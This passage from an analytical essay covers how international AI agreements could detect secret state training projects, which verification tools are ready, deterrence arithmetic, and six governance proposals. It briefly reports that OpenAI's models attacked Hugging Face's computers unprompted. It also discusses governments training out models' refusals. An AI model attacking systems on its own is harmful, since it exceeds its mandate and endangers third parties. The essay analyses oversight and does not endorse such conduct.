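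Better algorithms would also make a secret training run easier to hide. Performing 10^26 operations in a year now takes about 8,000 H100s. If algorithmic efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, training an equally capable model would take about 1,300 H100s a year later and about 220 the year after that. An agreement that also limited research could slow this decline, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller violations.

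What counts as a violation depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would exceed the lowest limit in three days but would take eight years to exceed the highest.

Developers can also split a training run between distant sites, although this makes it less efficient. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, had proposed registering every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that a government might link many smaller clusters instead, and proposes limiting each cluster's memory as well. In MIRI's simulations, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier training run and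 requires five times as many sites. The government would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might reveal the project.

### Researchers and informants

Scher, who works at MIRI, catalogued 28 ways to check whether countries are keeping to limits on AI research. Only eight are aimed at secret projects, including whistleblower programmes, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations. The other 20 apply to organisations or chips that a country has declared, or are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding a secret project.

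Relatively few people can advance frontier AI. Scher puts the number in the thousands or tens of thousands, depending on whom one counts. If several hundred of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, a foreign intelligence agency might notice, much as Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. It also allows any member to demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but no country has used that right.

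Rewards could encourage people to come forward. Since 2010 the US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion, with awards set at 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Scher suggests that governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Even so, exposing a secret project in a dictatorship would be far riskier than reporting financial misconduct in the United States.

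The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who know, as *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out. Suppose each person in a project has an independent 0.2% chance a year of exposing it. The chance that at least one person does so within a year is then 63% for a project of 500 people and 10% for a project of 50. The real figure could be much lower in a closed state, as Biopreparat's long secrecy suggests.

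AI that can do research weakens this kind of monitoring, because a project that once needed 500 people might manage with 50, leaving fewer who could quit or seek asylum. Scher writes that a secret programme needs both experts and compute today but may eventually need only compute. Automation would also make criminal penalties less effective. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but this assumes that most of the work is done by people, who can be deterred by the threat of prison.

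Automation would also help inspectors in some ways. Constant surveillance of an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than constant surveillance of a human researcher, so inspectors could screen everything a model writes on declared chips. Scher and Thiergart suggested training models to refuse to help break international agreements. They thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the models of 2024. However, a government that controlled a model's weights could try to train the refusal out of it.

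### Which tools are ready

Monitoring declared data centres also makes a hidden project harder to carry out. Without it, a government could test new methods on a small secret cluster and then use a large, known data centre for the main training run. Scher recommends reviewing the code for training runs on declared chips to look for unfamiliar methods.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think any of the six could eventually verify an agreement by itself. For now, a determined state could probably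 get round the technical methods, but those that rely on people could start with little preparation.

Governments could close some of that gap fairly soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, concludes that checking rules on AI in data centres seems possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware and build a data centre that all sides trusted to examine confidential records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment of checking simpler facts, such as how much compute a country has, where it is and how much of it goes to training. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware for the AI Futures Project's plan would cost less than $10 billion.

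Engineers are still at an early stage in developing tools to check what data centres are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes attaching a device to every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The device would keep a short mathematical fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later ask for the original data, confirm that it matched the fingerprint and check it for forbidden work. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. For larger systems, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic open questions, including whether optical signals need a boost after a device splits them and whether manufacturers could make enough of the equipment.

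| Tool | What it can find | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Secret projects of any size, with luck | Available now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 MW that nobody has disguised | Available now |
| On-site inspections | The number of chips at a declared site | Available now if the host country agrees |
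| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that go missing | Feasible, but no international system exists |
| Recording data traffic and rerunning declared work | Forbidden work on declared chips | Small pilots |
| Security features in chips | A chip's location and activity | Some features exist, but they are not secure enough against a determined state |
| Lie detectors | False answers in interviews | Not reliable |

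Inspections are the best developed of the methods that need a country's cooperation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready to use, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor continuously. The most demanding audits, meant to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

### When the risk of detection deters

Monitoring can prevent cheating even if it doesn't catch every cheat. Suppose a government gains *G* if a secret project succeeds and loses *P* if it is caught, and the chance of detection is *q*. The average gain from cheating is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qP*, which is positive only when *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *P*).

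If a secret project's success is worth 10 to a government and the penalty for getting caught is 40, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The necessary chance rises to 50% if the penalty is 10, and to 83% if the penalty is only 2. A project that might fail even if undetected is easier to deter. If it has only a 30% chance of success when nobody finds it, a success worth 10 is worth 3 on average. With a penalty of 10, the necessary chance of detection then falls from 50% to 23%.

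The formula assumes that a government that gets caught loses the prize. If it is caught after it has trained the model, it may keep the prize and suffer only the penalty. Detection then deters only if *q* × *P* is greater than *G*, a rule much like the one in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. With a prize of 10 and a penalty of 40, the chance of detection must now exceed 25%. With a penalty of 10, cheating would break even even if detection were certain, and a penalty of 2 could never deter it. Inspectors would therefore need to find the project before the model is trained.

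The longer a secret project takes, the more likely it is to be detected. If the chance of detection is 20% each year, it is 49% over three years and 89% over ten. Limiting the number of unmonitored chips therefore helps in two ways. It makes a secret project less powerful, and it slows the project down, which gives inspectors longer to find it.

False alarms weaken deterrence. In a discussion of *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, a critic objects that the argument works only if an alarm really means cheating. Suppose honest governments face a probability *f* of being punished by mistake. They then expect to lose *fP* even if they comply, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to (*G* + *fP*)/(*G* + *P*). If *G* and *P* are equal and *f* is 20%, the required chance rises from 50% to 60%. Governments that have seen many false alarms may also hesitate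 to punish anyone, which lowers *P*.

### Tests that would settle the question

Nobody has a good estimate of *q* for a secret AI project, but governments could measure parts of it. They could place known numbers of chips in ordinary buildings and ask a separate team to find them. The sites would range from 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, with many innocent buildings included for comparison. These tests would give detection and false-alarm rates for each size, and replace a limit that now depends on four missed data centres. The teams should search both with and without help from local utilities, since a hostile state would refuse it.

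A full count of chips would narrow the estimates of hidden compute. Manufacturers know how many they have made, and inspectors could compare that number with the chips found in data centres and those scrapped. A secret programme would have little compute for experiments if 50,000 H100-equivalents were missing, but could be as large as a leading lab if two million were. The United States could try this first with chips on its own territory, without waiting for China.

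Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes at declared sites and for attempts to defeat the monitoring equipment. A useful trial would run for months in a working data centre with thousands of chips, while a skilled team tried to train a model without being detected, because a test on one rack cannot show whether the method works at that scale.

Testing how well informants work is harder, because an exercise cannot reproduce the fear of prison. Smuggling cases offer some evidence. As more reach court, researchers could work out how many people knew about each scheme, how long it lasted and whether an insider, a journalist or a customs record exposed it.

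The hardest thing to measure is how far a small secret team could get once AI does most of the research. To test this, a supervised laboratory limited to 10,000 H100s could try to improve a model under the same constraints as a hidden project. If the laboratory fell steadily behind labs with more compute, a few missing chips would matter less, but if it kept up, inspectors would have to find much smaller sites than they can now. The experiment would carry some of the same danger as a hidden project, so it would need strict limits on how capable the model could become.

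## Governance options that would also bind governments

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. The Center for American Progress pointed out that they hadn't defined the mechanisms. Others have proposed mechanisms ranging from a halt that could last decades to a channel for reporting accidents.

To avoid the outcome the backfire argument predicts, a plan must cover military and intelligence projects as well as companies, without giving governments a new reason to hide those projects. These aims can conflict, because the more strictly a ban holds back other countries, the more a government could gain by secretly breaking it.

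### A halt led by the United States and China

MIRI has drafted one of the most detailed plans for stopping. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of its executive council. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

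MIRI's agreement would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The limit is very low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could legally repeat it.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored hardware, to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

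The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues worry about the steady improvement of algorithms, which they estimate at threefold a year, and even more about sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Inspectors would allow only methods from an agreed list in approved training runs, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars would stay legal.

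Scher and colleagues designed the agreement with state projects in mind. They list secret state-backed work inside member countries and other countries' refusal to join among the main ways it could fail. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

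Members would restrict chip exports to countries outside the agreement. If someone still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to actions that "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That wording could include cyberattacks and air strikes. The United States and China might be able to use force against a small country, but attacking each other's data centres could start a nuclear war. If either of them cheated, the most likely penalty would be that the other started racing again, which might not deter a government with a long head start.

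A halt also increases the reward for cheating, because even a slow secret project would eventually take the lead if everyone else had stopped. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. But the plan would make a secret project harder to carry out, because it would have few chips and no new published research to copy. Inspections would also give governments less reason to start one out of fear that a rival already had.

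Timing may be a bigger problem. The November 2025 draft concentrates on preventing new training. Scher and colleagues warned that once someone had trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive inspections. Given METR's findings at Anthropic, that point may be close or already past. Inspectors would then have to know what a finished model was working on, not just that it was running.

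Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Amodei's levels of agreement

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a halt, but the third step of his plan for pacing AI is to negotiate with China. He describes several levels of agreement. The least ambitious would ban narrow uses of AI that endanger everyone. A more ambitious one would have both countries test models before release. The most ambitious would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, a measure he compares to a cap on missiles.

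A ban on dangerous uses of AI could apply to armies as well as companies. It would be the easiest option for governments to sign because they would have to give up little, but it would hardly slow AI development. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it would also be hard to verify because forbidden work can look like permitted work.

Testing models before release could delay commercial products, but it would miss a model that an intelligence agency built only for its own use. To cover state projects, the two governments would have to test models before anyone used them internally.

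A speed limit on AI progress could slow the frontier, and it gives a government less reason to cheat than a halt does. Suppose the limit halves the pace of progress, and one government secretly keeps up the old pace. Each year it would gain six months of progress on a rival that complies, compared with 12 months under a halt. In practice it would gain less, because a hidden project would have fewer chips.

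In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Neither country had to disarm, and satellites could count the launchers, so neither had to trust the other. But the agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries fitted several to each missile. Labs could get around a badly designed speed limit in a similar way. For example, if they had to wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research, they could make each model a larger improvement on the last.

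Satellites cannot measure the speed of research, so inspectors would have to see which models a laboratory had, when it finished training them and what work the models did. A government would be much more reluctant to reveal this about a military laboratory than to let a satellite photograph a missile silo.

The main political objection is that Amodei wants China to cooperate while the United States keeps its lead. In November Amodei said Washington should pursue coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and he asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. China might refuse an agreement that froze such an advantage, as the Soviet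 Union refused the Baruch Plan.

The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War missile talks, and the two sides still reached agreements. The precedent applies only partly, because by 1972 they had roughly comparable nuclear forces, whereas China is behind the United States in AI. China might be more willing to accept a limit on the pace of AI development that let it catch up a little, but American politicians would be less willing to offer one.

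### The incident hotline and China's response

The two governments have so far discussed something much smaller. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls.

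Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words but called the technology AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

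A channel like this could matter if an AI system attacked foreign computers without anyone ordering it to, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. The victim's government might think a rival state was behind the attack and retaliate. A quick warning would offer another explanation, though the government would still have to decide whether to believe it. Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In the same speech, which *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is a modest form of the shared testing in Amodei's plan, because each country would still test only its own models.

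Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that month that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Unlike the White House accord with AI companies, this commitment applies directly to governments, but it covers how armies use AI, not how fast anyone develops it. Neither government has explained how the commitment will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

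None of this slows frontier AI. The hotline could cover accidents at state laboratories, but reporting an accident at a secret laboratory would reveal that the laboratory existed, so governments would probably use the hotline mostly for accidents at companies. Regular talks might still make a hidden race slightly less likely by giving each side better information about the other's intentions.

Sceptics can also point out that a hotline is useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Kelly and colleagues conclude instead that the two countries need to make a habit of talking before a crisis begins. IFP would go further and use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.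 The hotline would then be a step towards limits, though Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

China was much more hostile to the companies' appeals for a slowdown. Beijing called them fearmongering and said they came from a "Cold War playbook", according to a TechRadar feature also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, so it is hard to tell how much China objected to slowing down and how much to being described as a threat.

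Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports. China also kept talking after the United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This partly supports Amodei's view that limited cooperation can survive export controls. But China has not yet had to accept any limit on its own AI development, so its willingness to talk is weak evidence of how it would respond to a serious proposal to limit it.

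### Rewarding compliance with chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines four institutions:

- National regulators would review the risks of frontier training runs before they began, and might eventually have to approve each run. They would also audit large data centres.
- An International AI Agency would check that these regulators were doing their jobs, and would help countries share research and benefits. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency.
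- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let countries import the most advanced chips only if they complied with the agency's safeguards.
- The United States, its allies and AI companies would carry out frontier training together in a public-private partnership. It would begin with a pilot project and later absorb the partners' remaining projects.

Belfield's chip agreement would give countries better access to chips if they admitted inspectors, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty helps members obtain civilian nuclear technology. Current American controls restrict China's access however carefully its labs behave, so China cannot gain better access by opening its data centres. The agreement would give governments less reason to smuggle chips or hide their work, but it would also mean selling better chips to rivals, who might use them for military purposes.

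Belfield argues that the suppliers have unusual leverage. Each kind of dual-use nuclear equipment on the main export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, but for many of the steps in making advanced AI chips, only one to three companies can do the work. That leverage will shrink if China's lithography machine works. It also does little to bind the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

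The partnership would be a state project, so limits in its rules would apply to at least some government work. It would be hard to keep secret from the allies who helped run it. The partners would no longer have to race each other, and could agree to wait when a model looked dangerous. But the plan doesn't require them to go slowly. The partnership would also make it easier to pay for a frontier training run, which Belfield expected could use 2 × 10^29 operations and a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts in 2030.

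China could easily see the partnership as an American-led attempt to win the race. Agreements with adversaries come only in the last of the partnership's five phases, so for years China would face a larger and more united competitor. It might respond by moving its best researchers into a secret state laboratory. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra hostility between two competitors can cancel out the benefit of having fewer competitors.

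Belfield defends a joint project because he expects it to be less adversarial and harder to misuse than the alternatives, a megaproject run by one government or by a large technology company. That seems more likely if China can join the inspection agency and the chip agreement before the partnership becomes large. He also says his plans would make less sense if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training over many sites. Algorithms have improved quickly since 2024, so governments gain less influence over AI by controlling chips than he hoped.

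### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could also restrain each other without a treaty, as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one country came close to dominating the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

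A rival would start with spying and then secretly disrupt training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with computer viruses and finally with missiles. A government that expected all this would have less reason to try for dominance.

The threat is credible only if the government making it expects to lose less by attacking than by letting the project continue. Suppose that government would lose *L* if its rival came to dominate, and expects to lose *C* through retaliation if it attacks. If an attack would certainly work, the government should attack once it thinks the chance of domination is above *C*/*L*. With *L* at 100 and *C* at 20, that threshold is 20%. If an attack has only an even chance of stopping the project, the threshold rises to 40%. Neither government can calculate these numbers with any confidence, so one might attack a project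 that the other considered harmless.

Sabotage targets state projects and could slow the most dangerous work near the end of a race, but it would do little to slow ordinary commercial progress before then. Its greatest weakness is that it gives governments a strong reason to hide their data centres, because saboteurs can only target sites they know about. Even at a known site, the last stage of a race may be hard to recognise, because chips automating AI research can look from outside like chips serving customers.

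Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor is a discouraging precedent. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack increased Iraq's commitment to getting a bomb and led it to begin a secret weapons programme, although by a slower technical route.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest ways to make the threat of sabotage safer. Governments could make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors confirm that a project was not a bid for dominance. These measures would help, but a government that expects sabotage has good reason to keep inspectors away from its most valuable sites. If rivals could agree on such thorough inspections, they could probably agree on limits too, and would depend less on threats.

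### Preparing now and limiting later

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock argue that democratic governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to regulate later. Governments would hire experts, gather information about AI and give regulators flexible legal powers. Winter and Bullock would accept almost any cost to taxpayers but very little harm to innovation. They think that even if 95% of the programmes proved useless, the rest could justify the spending, because AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

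They doubt that governments can write good rules for a technology they do not yet understand. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete almost immediately. They also accept part of the backfire argument, since they expect research to continue in authoritarian states if democracies restrict it. They think a treaty against frontier AI is a bad idea and has no realistic chance in the near future.

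The plan deliberately does not slow development, so it gives companies and governments nothing new to evade. It would cover state projects only if the new regulators were allowed to inspect them. If lawmakers exempt the military, as they usually do, the regulators could know a lot about OpenAI but nothing about a Pentagon laboratory. A government with more AI experts would also find it easier to start its own laboratory.

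Better preparation could make a rushed state takeover less likely. Winter and Bullock discuss a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government will suddenly grasp the importance of advanced AI, ban private work on it and spend trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. A government that had spent years building expertise might respond differently.

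The obvious danger is waiting too long. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that institutions often fail to respond to exponential trends in time, citing the International Energy Agency, which underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, and that chips get harder to track as they spread. Winter and Bullock would answer that this is why governments should start building capacity now. Their answer would be stronger if governments also decided in advance what evidence would trigger limits, because otherwise officials could respond to each warning sign by calling for more information.

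Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on preparing society. They expect AI to be transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They think the speed at which AI affects the world will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capabilities. They therefore call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

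Resilience is useful in a hidden race because it can work even if nobody finds the secret project. A hospital with secure computers is better protected against an AI cyberattack whether the model came from a company or from an undeclared military laboratory. Better disease monitoring would help against a biological weapon from either source.

Scher and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They say some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be much cheaper to carry out than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers' AI may be able to break into systems before anyone secures them. Resilience would reduce the damage from many attacks, but might be little use against an AI much more capable than the defenders. The dispute is partly about whether such an AI is likely, so evidence on how far automated research can go would help settle it.

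### Comparing the six options

The ratings below are judgements, and assume that governments carry out each plan roughly as its supporters describe it.

| Option | Would it slow frontier AI? | Does it reach state projects? | Effect on the incentive to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's verified halt | Yes, more than any other option | Yes, if inspectors can find them | Raises the reward for cheating, but reduces fear of rivals and makes a secret project harder |
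| Amodei's levels of agreement | Only the speed limit clearly would | Yes for a ban on uses or a speed limit that covers governments; testing before release would miss unreleased models | A speed limit rewards cheating less than a halt |
| US–China hotline and dialogue | No | Only if a government chooses to report its own accidents | Lowers it slightly |
| Belfield's institutions | Not necessarily, though the partners could agree to wait | Yes for the shared project; others only if their governments join | Lower for countries that can earn chips, higher for rivals left out |
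| Deterrence by sabotage | Perhaps near the end of a race | Yes, if rivals can find them | Raises it sharply |
| Building capacity and resilience | No, until governments decide to impose limits | Regulators might not, but resilience protects against hidden projects too | Little change |
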